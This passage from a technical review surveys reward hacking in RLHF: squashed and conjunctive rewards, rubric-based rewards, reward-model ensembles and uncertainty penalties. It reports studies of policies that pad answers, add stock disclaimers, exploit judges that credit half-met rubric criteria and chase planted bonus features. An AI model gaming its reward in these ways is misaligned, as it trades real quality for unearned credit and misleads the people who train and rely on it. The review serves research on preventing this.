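| Wrong, 800 words | 4.0 | 0.731 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, 2,000 words | 10.0 | 0.999 | 1.5 |

The sigmoid is an increasing function, so it doesn't change the ranking, and best-of-n still returns the 2,000-word wrong answer. Capping the credit for length changes the ranking so that best-of-n returns the correct answer.

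Squashing does matter under a KL penalty, because the optimised policy multiplies each response's probability in proportion to exp(score/β). With β at 0.5, the raw scores favour the 2,000-word wrong answer over the correct one by a factor of e¹³, or about 440,000. The squashed scores favour it by a factor of 2.1. Since squashed scores never differ by more than 1, no response can gain on another by more than e², or 7.4, at this β. In general the limit is exp(range/β), and no single response can become more likely by a larger factor than that either. This also rules out the heavy-tailed rewards that defeat a plain KL penalty. (The final normalisation already bounds the score of a Llama-based reward model, but probably too far out to help.)

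The limit depends on β. It is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, but at 0.005, the value in the main experiment on squashed rewards, it is e²⁰⁰, an 87-digit number that is too large to constrain the policy. The only remaining restraint is that the curve flattens at high scores. An extra hundred words adds 0.12 to the squashed score of an answer level with the reference, but only 0.003 to that of an answer five points above it, so the policy gains little from adding more words once it scores well.

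It also gains little reward from improving in other ways. Correcting a wrong 300-word answer raises its squashed score by 0.44, but correcting a wrong 2,000-word answer raises it by only 0.0008, because padding has already earned nearly all the available reward. The squashed total is no longer additive in length and correctness, but it rewards extra length more when the answer is wrong, which is the reverse of what we want. Going from 200 words to 800 adds 0.45 to a correct answer's score and 0.61 to a wrong one's.

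Capping the reward for each feature avoids this, since a policy that has reached the cap for length can still gain reward by being right. But a developer has to name the feature, isolate its contribution and choose the point at which it stops adding reward. The obvious choice is the top of the feature's training range, which a developer could easily find for length. It's unclear how to do any of this for flattery.

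### Squashing the total score in practice

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, call their version Preference as Reward (PAR). For each prompt, the reference policy writes some answers of its own, ten by default, and the policy's reward is the average of

σ(r − r_ref)

over those answers. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the probability that the reward model would prefer the policy's answer to the reference policy's. One reference answer turned out to work about as well as ten.

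The experiments compared PAR with other ways of treating the score by training Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. DeepSeek-V3 judged each trained policy's AlpacaEval answers against those of the reference policy.

| Reward used in PPO | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| No PPO (reference policy) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
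| Score clipped to one standard deviation around running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| ODIN's quality head | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Log of the sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Score rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Padding alone doesn't explain why a policy would win only one comparison in a thousand. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one of the raw-score policies strung together meaningless technical and cosmic vocabulary, which is closer to an adversarial string than to a supernormal stimulus such as a gull's giant egg. Another, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, praised the Caribbean at length and gave no prices, which looks more like ordinary verbosity.

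ODIN's quality head led to the longest answers, even though it was trained to be uncorrelated with length. The clipped reward also failed, because its floor and ceiling follow the running mean and so rise with the policy's scores.

The reason PAR worked is less clear. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum did nearly as well, even though it is linear and has no flat top. Dividing every score by the range is equivalent to multiplying β by that range. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds a quarter, so PAR also acts like a KL penalty at least four times as strong. Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 without squashing the reward also improved the win rate, as did capping the score. Part of PAR's advantage may therefore come from a stronger effective KL penalty. The flat top probably helps too, because during a second epoch of training the win rate declined with the rescaled reward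 but held up with PAR.

Another measurement supports flattening the reward. The reward model's predicted probability that the policy's answer would beat the reference answer tracked the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points in raw score. Above that, the relationship weakened. In this experiment, then, leads much larger than 1.4 were a weak indicator of quality, so a reward that gives little extra credit for them loses little useful information.

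PAR didn't remove the incentive to write more. The policy trained with it still produced answers a third longer than the reference policy's. PAR also did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly kept the win rate from falling after that checkpoint, so developers could stop training at almost any point in a long stretch.

In tests of four base models on a second dataset, PAR kept Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B from collapsing under PPO, while Qwen3-4B did not collapse with or without it. The effect was smaller under GRPO. Llama's win rate fell from 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended at 62% with PAR, while DPO, which has no reward model to exploit, reached about 74%.

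Fu and colleagues think the effect was smaller because GRPO has no critic, the extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards and that very large rewards destabilise. Another reason may be that GRPO divides centred scores by the group's standard deviation. If a group has two scores, 5 and 10 points above the reference, squashing turns them into 0.9933 and 0.99995. Centring and dividing then gives −1 and 1, the same values as the raw scores would give. Any group whose scores all lie on the flat part of the curve therefore loses most of the benefit of squashing. Running GRPO without the division would show which explanation is right.

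### Squashing each property and adding

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a similar curve from a definition of the goal. Call a response good if people would prefer it to some reference answer. The trained policy should produce responses roughly as the reference policy would if it kept only good ones, which means multiplying each response's probability by p(good)^(1/β). The KL-penalised optimum multiplies it by exp(u/β), where u is whatever reward the developer supplies. The two agree when u = log p(good), and for a Bradley-Terry reward model that is

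u = log σ(r − r_ref).

When r is well below the reference answer's reward, u rises almost one-for-one with r. Above that point, u flattens towards zero, so it is bounded above but not below.

Suppose one response would beat the reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Hardly anybody could tell the two apart, but with β = 1, the raw scores make the policy favour the second by an extra factor of 10. With the transformed scores, the extra factor is only 1.01.

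Wang and colleagues trained small reward models for helpfulness and for harmlessness on Anthropic's preference data and ran PPO at many values of β. For helpfulness, the reference score was the 85th percentile of the reference policy's own samples. For harmlessness, it came from stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". The transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw one at every KL divergence they compared, according to two evaluators. The PAR comparison did not match on KL divergence, so this is better evidence that the shape of the curve matters, and not just its scale.

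Training on the raw rewards had also produced more lists (for helpfulness) and more advice to see a doctor, lawyer or therapist (for harmlessness). Each pattern appeared in a much smaller share of responses with the transformed reward. Centring the score without the log-sigmoid didn't help, which is expected in theory because subtracting the same number from the score of every response to a prompt leaves the optimum unchanged. Using the log-sigmoid without centring made the results worse.

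The more interesting result concerns the two rewards together. Adding two log-sigmoid terms gives

log σ(a) + log σ(b) = log [σ(a) × σ(b)],

where a and b are the leads over the reference on each property. If judgements of the two properties are independent for a given response, the product is the probability that the response is good on both, so the sum ranks responses by a logical AND. In Wang and colleagues' example, one response has a 90% chance of being good on each property, and another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total, because the surplus on one property exactly repays the shortfall on the other. The products are 0.81 and 0.45, so with β at 1 the transformed reward favours the balanced response by an extra factor of 1.8.

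This works because a surplus can add only a limited amount to the score. A response that matches the reference on a property scores log 0.5, or −0.69, on that property. That score cannot rise above zero, so further improvement can add at most 0.69 points, while the penalty for a shortfall on another property keeps growing with its size. If the two properties are correctness and length in the invented model, and the reference is a correct 200-word answer, the correct 300-word answer scores −1.17 and the wrong 2,000-word answer scores −2.13, so here squashing does change which response best-of-n returns.

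Wang and colleagues tested the sum of log-sigmoids with PPO and with best-of-n, choosing among up to 191 samples. In best-of-n, it beat every weighted sum of the raw scores, and the selected responses scored more evenly on the two properties. Squashing a single reward doesn't change how best-of-n ranks the samples, so the gain there must come from the sum acting as a logical AND of the two properties.

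The result may be weaker than it looks, for two reasons. A response counted as a win only if it beat the median on both properties, which is nearly what the AND optimises. The evaluator was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it presumably shared any biases in those data. Another limitation is that the method treats each reward model as a whole. If lists raise the helpfulness score, a response with lists counts as more helpful, and the AND does not correct for this.

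### Toads and the direction of movement

Jörg-Peter Ewert tested how toads combine shape and movement by moving cardboard shapes past them and measuring how readily they tried to catch the shapes. Toads tried to catch a bar that moved lengthwise, as a worm does. Within limits, they responded more strongly when the bar was made longer in its direction of movement, but less strongly when it was extended perpendicular to that direction. These effects held whichever way the bar crossed the toad's field of view.

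Adding a shape cue to a movement cue can't produce this pattern. If the cues were additive, the toads' responses to a horizontal bar moving sideways and a vertical bar moving up or down would add up to the same total as their responses to a horizontal bar moving up or down and a vertical bar moving sideways. But toads respond strongly to both bars that move lengthwise and weakly to both that don't, so their responses are far from additive. This is the same interaction test as the one with short, long, correct and wrong answers.

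A toad's response is configural in shape and direction, but it could be close to additive if the shape is measured by its extent along the path and its extent across the path. Most of the rule is then that extent along the path strengthens the response and extent across it weakens it. The response is still not entirely additive, since the two effects interacted when Ewert used squares, which grow in both directions at once. Whether a reward model is additive likewise depends on what counts as a feature.

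The toad's ability to tell shapes apart also depends on inhibition from a neighbouring part of the brain. After damage to that region, the cells that normally respond to worm-like shapes also responded to large moving objects, and the toads were poor at telling shapes apart.

A toad that recognizes prey by a combination of features won't mistake a large object for prey unless it is also shaped and moving like prey. But any cardboard strip with the right orientation can still fool the toad, and up to a point a longer strip works better.

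### Adding cues or taking the strongest

Minkowski summation connects simple addition to other ways of combining cues. Raise each contribution to the power p, add the results and take the p-th root:

(c₁^p + c₂^p + …)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is ordinary addition. As p grows, the strongest cue counts for more, and in the limit the total equals the strongest cue. Minkowski's formula normally uses p of at least 1, but it extends naturally to negative exponents, which move the total towards the weakest cue. The table compares a balanced response, with contributions of 2 and 1.5, to a lopsided one, with contributions of 0.1 and 3.

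| p | Balanced response | Lopsided response |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| −1 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Minus infinity | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Addition scores the balanced response slightly higher. Every version with p at 2 or above scores the lopsided one higher, so a non-additive reward can be easier to exploit through a single feature than an additive one. Only combinations that give more weight to the weakest cue make this harder. The direction in which a reward model's features interact therefore matters more than whether the model is configural.

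### Length credit that depends on the prompt

Some questions deserve long answers, so a fixed correction for length will sometimes penalise a good one. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, let the prompt decide. Their reward model, ALBM, has a quality head and a length head, kept apart in much the same way as ODIN's, and a third head that reads only the prompt and outputs a weight g(x). The score is

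r_quality + g(x) × r_length.

They trained it on WebGPT, starting from Vicuna-7B, and used PPO to train a policy with each reward model. GPT-4o judged each policy's answers against those of the policy trained on an uncorrected reward model. The last two columns give wins minus losses in percentage points.

| Reward model | Average length | Length-sensitive data | Length-neutral data |
|---|---|---|---|
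| None (starting policy) | 198 | −40 | −28 |
| Uncorrected | 261 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced data | 125 | −36 | −4 |
| ODIN | 206 | −14 | +8 |
| ALBM | 228 | +10 | +8 |

ALBM and ODIN did equally well on length-neutral data. ALBM did better only on length-sensitive data, where ODIN had removed a reward that people would have given. The policy's answers grew by 15% in training instead of 32%.

The reward model's own accuracy improved less, from 62.2% to 63.2%. On length-neutral pairs, ALBM still picked the wrong response 47% of the time, which is better than the uncorrected model's 64% but close to guessing. Bu and colleagues sorted these pairs by the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, so the labels describe the outcome of each comparison and are only a rough guide to what the question calls for.

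ALBM's weight on length, like the weights in ArmoRM, is constant for any one prompt, so where it is high, padding raises the reward for wrong answers as much as for right ones. ALBM is useful for teaching a policy when longer answers are appropriate, but the credit it gives for length doesn't depend on what the extra words contain.

*CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write new criteria for every prompt, such as depth of explanation or logical flow. The judge scores the response on each criterion, and the total is again a weighted sum. On the hard chat questions of RewardBench, CARMO raised GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 80.4% with an ordinary judging prompt to 82.4%.

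Gupta and colleagues also relabelled a preference dataset with CARMO and trained policies on it. All four combinations of policy and training method did better than with the original labels, but in each the raw win rate rose more than the length-controlled one, which usually means the answers got longer. The gap was largest for Mistral-7B with SWEPO, a method that trains on several responses at once. Its raw rate rose from 14.9% to 21.1% and its length-controlled rate from 20.3% to 22.6%. CARMO was meant to stop judges from rewarding superficial features, but these results suggest that length was still rewarded somewhere. The training also used a fixed set of responses, so the policies could not generate new ones that exploited weaknesses in the criteria.

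A theorem in Gupta and colleagues' paper shows that for any finite list of criteria, there is some true reward that the list doesn't track at all. They use it to argue against fixed rubrics, but it also applies to a list written for one prompt, since that list is finite too.

### Rubrics and the ways policies game them

By 2026, many developers had moved from a single learned score to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) quotes a medical criterion that is met if the answer includes the fact that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

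A rubric is an additive reward with a cap on every feature. A response earns nothing extra for repeating a point or for length alone. If the only problem with reward models were that a policy can increase one feature without limit, rubrics should largely solve it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three frontier models checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited. The exploitation rate is the share, by weight, of that new credit that all three models rejected.

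| Judge during training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, more than half of what the policy was learning was how to get undeserved credit. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

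The most common error was giving credit to a response that met only one half of a criterion requiring two things. This accounted for 32.9% of the 53,447 undeserved credits, even though the grading prompt told the judge to return "true" only if every part was met. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but each type of error made up almost the same share for both.

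A second problem remained even with a better judge. In the medical run with the strong judge, the frontier models preferred the trained policy's answer to the original's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

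Mahmoud and colleagues think this happens because rubrics mostly list things to include. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, and the policy's success on those criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Its success on criteria that require accuracy or the absence of something fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers got much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The policy couldn't earn more by exaggerating one feature, so it covered more of them. This explanation fits well with how the reward is calculated, but the evidence is a correlation from one training run per setting, and nobody has yet shown that reweighting the rubric would fix the problem.

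Some criteria require only a disclaimer. According to the survey, safety criteria of this type carried 8.4% of the weight, and a policy can meet one by adding a stock line about consulting a healthcare provider. In 2024, Wang and colleagues' policies had already learned to add the same line with a reward model that had no rubric.

### A capped bonus is enough

In a controlled experiment, reported in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on a rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The feature was a specific word, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The bonus is all or nothing, so it is capped at 0.5 and repeating the feature doesn't increase it.

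Across two datasets and four features, the policy exploited the bonus in six of eight runs. In those runs, the rubric score excluding the bonus then levelled off or fell. The policy trained on health questions with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before training.

The runs also give some evidence about which features a policy exploits first. Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It began sooner when the feature had appeared with good answers early in training and much later when it had appeared with bad ones, as the covariance between a feature and the score would predict, though this pattern rests on six runs. Once exploitation had begun, the rewarded format spread more slowly than the other features. It was also the hardest of the four to produce on request. When told to use each feature, Qwen3-4B managed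 the format 66% of the time and the other three at least 95% of the time.

When the bonus for a feature is capped, as with the planted preference for bold type, the policy uses the feature in too many answers but doesn't overuse it within each one. This is probably better for users than unlimited exaggeration, but the policy is still optimising the wrong objective.

### What a conjunction can and can't block

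A conjunctive reward requires several features together, so padding can't make up for a wrong answer. But a correct answer of 2,000 words still scores higher than a correct answer of 300. To prevent this, the reward for length must also be capped.

Each condition also needs a detector. Suppose a reward has ten conditions, and each detector wrongly passes 5% of the responses that fail its condition. If the errors are independent, a response that fails all ten has practically no chance of passing. But a policy can meet nine conditions and fail only the tenth. One in 20 such responses passes, so best-of-64 sampling from them has a 96% chance of finding at least one that does. Optimisation will exploit the condition whose detector most often passes failing responses. Independence is also doubtful, because Mahmoud and colleagues found the same kinds of error in the same proportions in two quite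 different judges.

Strict conjunctions also make training harder. If a policy meets each of ten conditions half the time, independently, all ten hold in one response out of 1,024. With GRPO and groups of eight, more than 99% of groups would contain no successful response, so every member would score zero and the policy would learn nothing from them. A sum would give different scores within nearly every group. Fu and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem with a sigmoid shifted three points to the right and made three times as steep. Its slope at the starting point is nearly 700 times smaller than PAR's. The policy improved slowly at first and still began to exploit the reward after the curve's abrupt rise.

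Summed log-sigmoids largely avoid the problem. They rank responses as an AND would, but a response that falls far short on one property still gains almost a full point of reward for each point it improves on that property. They need graded scores, but a rubric's judge only gives yes-or-no answers.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes a more selective design. It prioritizes criteria that a deterministic program can check and shows the judge model only the context it needs for each criterion. It then combines the results in a hierarchy that treats critical violations, such as repetitive text or inconsistent language, separately from the rest. The absence of these two violations is much harder to fake than a compound medical claim. Most responses from a competent policy avoid both from the start, so vetoing the responses that don't would leave enough variation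 in the scores to learn from.

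## Ensembles of reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping that a response that exploits one won't exploit the rest. This doesn't require a list of features to correct, but the models must make different mistakes.

### Mean, minimum and penalties for disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning several scores into one reward:

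- the mean of the scores;
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the scores;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, so that a response loses reward when the models disagree about it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance, and the difference matters for exaggerated features.

Three versions of the invented reward model each give 2 points for a correct answer, but for every hundred words beyond 200 they add 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 points respectively. The last column uses λ = 0.5.

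| Response | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − standard deviation | Mean − ½ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 300 words | 2.9, 2.5, 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Wrong, 1,000 words | 7.2, 4.0, 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Wrong, 3,000 words | 25.2, 14.0, 2.8 | 14.0 | 2.8 | 4.9 | −27.8 |

Averaging several linear heads gives another linear head. In this example, its weight on length is 0.5, so it is just as easy to exploit as the original invented model.

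The minimum ranks the correct answer above the 1,000-word wrong answer but not above the 3,000-word one. All three heads have a positive weight on length, so the minimum keeps rising with length, at the rate of the smallest weight. If the third head's weight on length were zero, padding could not lift a wrong answer above 0 points, whereas the mean's weight would fall only from 0.5 to 0.47. But the minimum can also fail to reward a good feature if even one head has not learned its value.

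Subtracting the standard deviation has a similar weakness. Each head's credit for length is proportional to the extra length, so the standard deviation between heads is too. The penalty lowers the slope from 0.5 to 0.17 per hundred words but never exceeds the reward. A variance penalty grows with the square of the extra length, so it eventually exceeds the reward if the heads disagree at all. In the example, the net reward for padding peaks at about 670 words. With weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which have the same mean but a smaller spread, it would peak at 7,700 words.

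All the rules except the mean also require the models' scores to share a zero point. Bradley-Terry training doesn't set one, and if one model added 30 points to every score, its score would never be the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero.

### Shared and individual weights

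Write the weight vector of each head as a part that all the heads share plus a part of its own, wᵢ = s + uᵢ. The mean of k heads is then

s + (u₁ + … + u_k)/k.

If the individual parts are independent and of similar size, averaging k heads shrinks them by a factor of about √k, so four heads halve them and a hundred reduce them to a tenth. Averaging doesn't change the shared part. In the example, the individual parts on length are 0.4, 0 and −0.4, which average to zero, leaving only the shared part, s = 0.5.

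Disagreement between the heads depends only on the individual parts, so a penalty for disagreement can't detect an error that all the heads share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a more general version for any set of evaluators. If an error common to all of them is counted as quality instead, every score stays the same, so no statistic computed from the scores can distinguish the two descriptions. Finding the error requires an outside measure of quality, such as a check of whether the answer is right.

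*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to expect averaging to help. Its bound implies that if a proxy reward is close to the true reward on the base model's responses, gains in the proxy carry over to the true reward. Averaging brings the proxy closer by cancelling members' individual errors, but as members are added, the average approaches the reward they share, which may still overvalue length.

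### Ensembles with random label errors

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They trained proxy reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on these labels. Each ensemble had five proxies that differed only in their random seed, which sets the head's starting weights and the order of the training data. In a second version of the data, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges.

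With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies ended with gold scores about 30% higher than the average single proxy, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation in either case, but the mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy.

PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the late decline in gold score but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented the decline without a notable loss in performance. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a β of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

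These results support using the minimum or the variance penalty, but the experimental design favours ensembles in two ways. Random label errors affect long and short answers alike, so they don't lead all five proxies to overvalue the same feature, as a real preference for length among judges would. And if the proxies learned a bias from the gold model, exploiting that bias would raise the gold score and look like an improvement.

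### Different fine-tuning, different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks. They also varied the pretraining of the underlying language model, which Coste and colleagues had held fixed. For each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five T5 models from scratch with different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

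The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out preference pairs, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point for the two preference tasks. But when two of the largest models each picked the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, they chose the same one only 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% of the time if they didn't.

The same experiment roughly measures the shared and individual parts. Picking the best of 64 summaries raised the selecting model's score by 2.21 on average. Models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds scored those summaries 1.96 higher than a random one, and models with different pretraining scored them 1.68 higher. So about 11% of the apparent gain was specific to the fine-tuning seed, another 13% was specific to the pretraining seed, and 76% was shared by all the models. If scores are roughly Gaussian,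 averaging five models with different pretraining would reduce the individual share from 24% to about 6%. The shared 76% contains both real improvements and shared errors, and more seeds wouldn't separate them.

The table shows how often the selected responses beat those of the starting policy, with reward models of 3 billion parameters.

| Reward | Summaries, best-of-64 | Helpfulness, best-of-32 |
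|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Varying the pretraining helped more than varying the fine-tuning. Taking the minimum score did slightly worse here than taking the mean, although it did better for summaries with the smallest reward models. The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same preferences, so it probably shared some of the ensembles' biases. PaLM 2, a language model that wasn't trained on those preferences, also rated the ensembles' responses above those of single models, but by its ratings, quality declined more during reinforcement learning.

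Even the more diverse ensembles could be overoptimised. With the smallest reward models on the summarisation task, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the judge's score from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single model. For the mean of five models with different pretraining, the score fell from −0.34 to −0.82.

### Exploits that the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which trained policies had moved away from both the starting policy and the preference data. They found five that the ensemble didn't prevent, across the three tasks:

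- On helpfulness, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, from about 8% in both the preferred and the rejected responses of the preference data.
- On Reddit posts, summaries became twice as long, and the longest stretch they copied from the post doubled too.
- On news articles, where the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

On average, the preferred Reddit summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones and much shorter than those the policies wrote after training. This is better evidence of exaggeration than a preference for length would be, but these are again averages, so they don't show how many of the policies' summaries were longer than any in the data.

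Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembling fails here because all the members reward these features. This is less certain for lists. In their results, the share of lists reached about 50% with the ensemble and with three of its five members, which suggests that the other two rewarded lists less. The ensemble in this test averaged its members' scores. If either of the other two had no positive weight on lists, taking the lowest score instead might have prevented that exploit.

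They attribute the missing disagreement to how ensembles estimate uncertainty, which they do well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy into that distant region, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Different seeds produce different random errors, but every member learns from the same judges' choices. Training each member on a separate sample of preferences wouldn't fully solve this, since samples from judges who like lists will all favour lists.

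### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent direct tests are few and mostly small. Afrin and Shihab measured how much independent information a panel of evaluators contains. If the errors of k evaluators have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. In an audit with models from three families, a panel of four had an effective size of about 1.5. That implies a ρ of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of evaluators would be worth only 1.8 independent ones.

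The true figure may be higher, because Afrin and Shihab had to measure quality with another learned model, and they prove that random errors in such a measure look exactly like errors shared by the whole panel.

A second audit avoided this problem by using GSM8K, where solutions are either right or wrong. Five evaluators chose among 32 solutions written by a language model with 360 million parameters, which solved only 3% of the problems it attempted. On 120 test problems, the mean selected a correct solution 12 times, the minimum and the uncertainty penalty 13 times each, and the single evaluator that had done best on earlier data 9 times. The full panel was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than its members were individually, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Ensembling seems to have helped a little, but the one-problem difference between the combining rules is too small to show which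 is best.

Reinforcement learning gave a less favourable result in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). The reward was the average log-probability that four language models gave to "Yes" when evaluating a solution. Three were frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and the fourth was the Qwen policy itself. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, then fell while the average reward kept rising.

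These evaluators came from different developers, so they differed in much more than random seed. But they were prompted language models without trained reward heads, and one of them was the policy itself, which is an obvious weakness. The average score also doesn't show whether the policy exploited an error common to all four evaluators or errors in only some of them.

The best evidence on shared biases in trained reward models comes from the five that Fein and colleagues tested. All five penalised a hedge at the start of an answer, so taking the mean or minimum of their scores would not remove that penalty. Only DeBERTa rewarded padding in maths solutions, so taking the minimum of suitably scaled scores would stop a policy from exploiting that preference. Reward models from different developers can therefore share a bias about one easily added feature but not another, and we can't predict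 which from the number of models.

Researchers could separate the effects of shared data and shared pretraining by varying them independently. They would train reward models on preference sets with opposite length biases, starting from the same pretrained model and from different ones, then pad a fixed set of answers to measure how much weight each model gives to length.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

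Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. Putting several linear heads on one shared network takes less, but then the members share the same features and can differ only in their heads. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports in its review of earlier work that ensembles are better at preventing exploitation when each member also has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable changes to the network.

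Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, reduce the overhead differently, by fine-tuning several reward models and averaging their weights, entry by entry, into a single model. For linear heads on a fixed hidden state, this is identical to averaging the scores, because the mean of wᵢ · h equals the mean weight vector dotted with h. Averaging the weights therefore leaves the shared part s unchanged.

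When the lower layers differ as well, averaging their weights could easily produce a useless network. According to Google DeepMind's slides on the method, it works because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model remain linearly connected, which means that interpolating between the weights of two of them still gives a working model. WARM therefore can't combine separately pretrained models, which made the more effective ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Averaging the weights also leaves only one score, so developers can't take a minimum or measure disagreement.

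Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't completely remove spurious correlations or biases in the preference data, as Montti reports in *Search Engine Journal*. It shouldn't be expected to remove a bias toward a feature that every fine-tuned model has learned to reward.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

An ensemble infers uncertainty from disagreement. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, instead measure how unfamiliar a hidden state is, using only one reward model. The uncertainty of a response with final hidden state h is

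U(h) = b √(hᵀM⁻¹h).

The matrix M is the sum of hhᵀ over all responses in the preference data, plus a small constant on the diagonal to make it invertible. The number b sets the width of the confidence interval. If the training data contain many large values along some direction, M is large and its inverse is small in that direction, so moving along it adds little uncertainty. Moving along a direction that hardly occurs in the data adds a lot.

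This looks like a direct remedy for features outside the training range, but it has the same problem as the standard deviation. Start at a hidden state h₀ and move a distance t along a unit vector v. The reward rises by t(w · v). The slope of U increases with t but never exceeds b√(vᵀM⁻¹v). If the developer subtracts γU from the reward, the slope of the result falls towards

w · v − γb√(vᵀM⁻¹v).

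If this is positive, the gain continues despite the penalty, however far the policy goes, but if it is negative, the penalty eventually stops any further gain.

Suppose a reward model has learned from 100,000 responses and gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two features, which are separate, uncorrelated entries of h. Length, in hundreds of words, has a mean square of 9 in the data, and the other feature has the value 1 in ten responses and 0 in the rest. With b = 10 and γ = 1, the limiting penalties are:

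| Feature | Sum of squares in the data | Reward per unit | Penalty per unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 | Never blocked |
| Rare feature | 10 | 0.5 | 3.2 | Blocked |

A 5,000-word answer would gain 25 points for its length and lose about half a point to the penalty, even if no training response had more than 1,000 words. Squaring U would eventually make the penalty larger than the reward, but with these numbers only for answers longer than 450,000 words.

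The penalty is so small because the formula measures uncertainty about the weights on the assumption that the true reward is approximately linear in the hidden state. A hundred thousand responses determine the slope for length very precisely within the training range. They don't establish that the same slope holds beyond it, which is what matters for a supernormal stimulus. Last-layer uncertainty is therefore better suited to features that were rare in the data than to extreme values of common ones. (In a Llama-based model the final normalisation stops h from moving indefinitely in any direction, so the reward and the penalty both level off.)

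Zhang and colleagues also propose a less cautious method, AdvPO. It doesn't penalise each response separately. It looks for the least favourable head within the confidence region, judged by the policy's average response. With g for the policy's average hidden state minus that of a set of reference responses, the solution is

w − b M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

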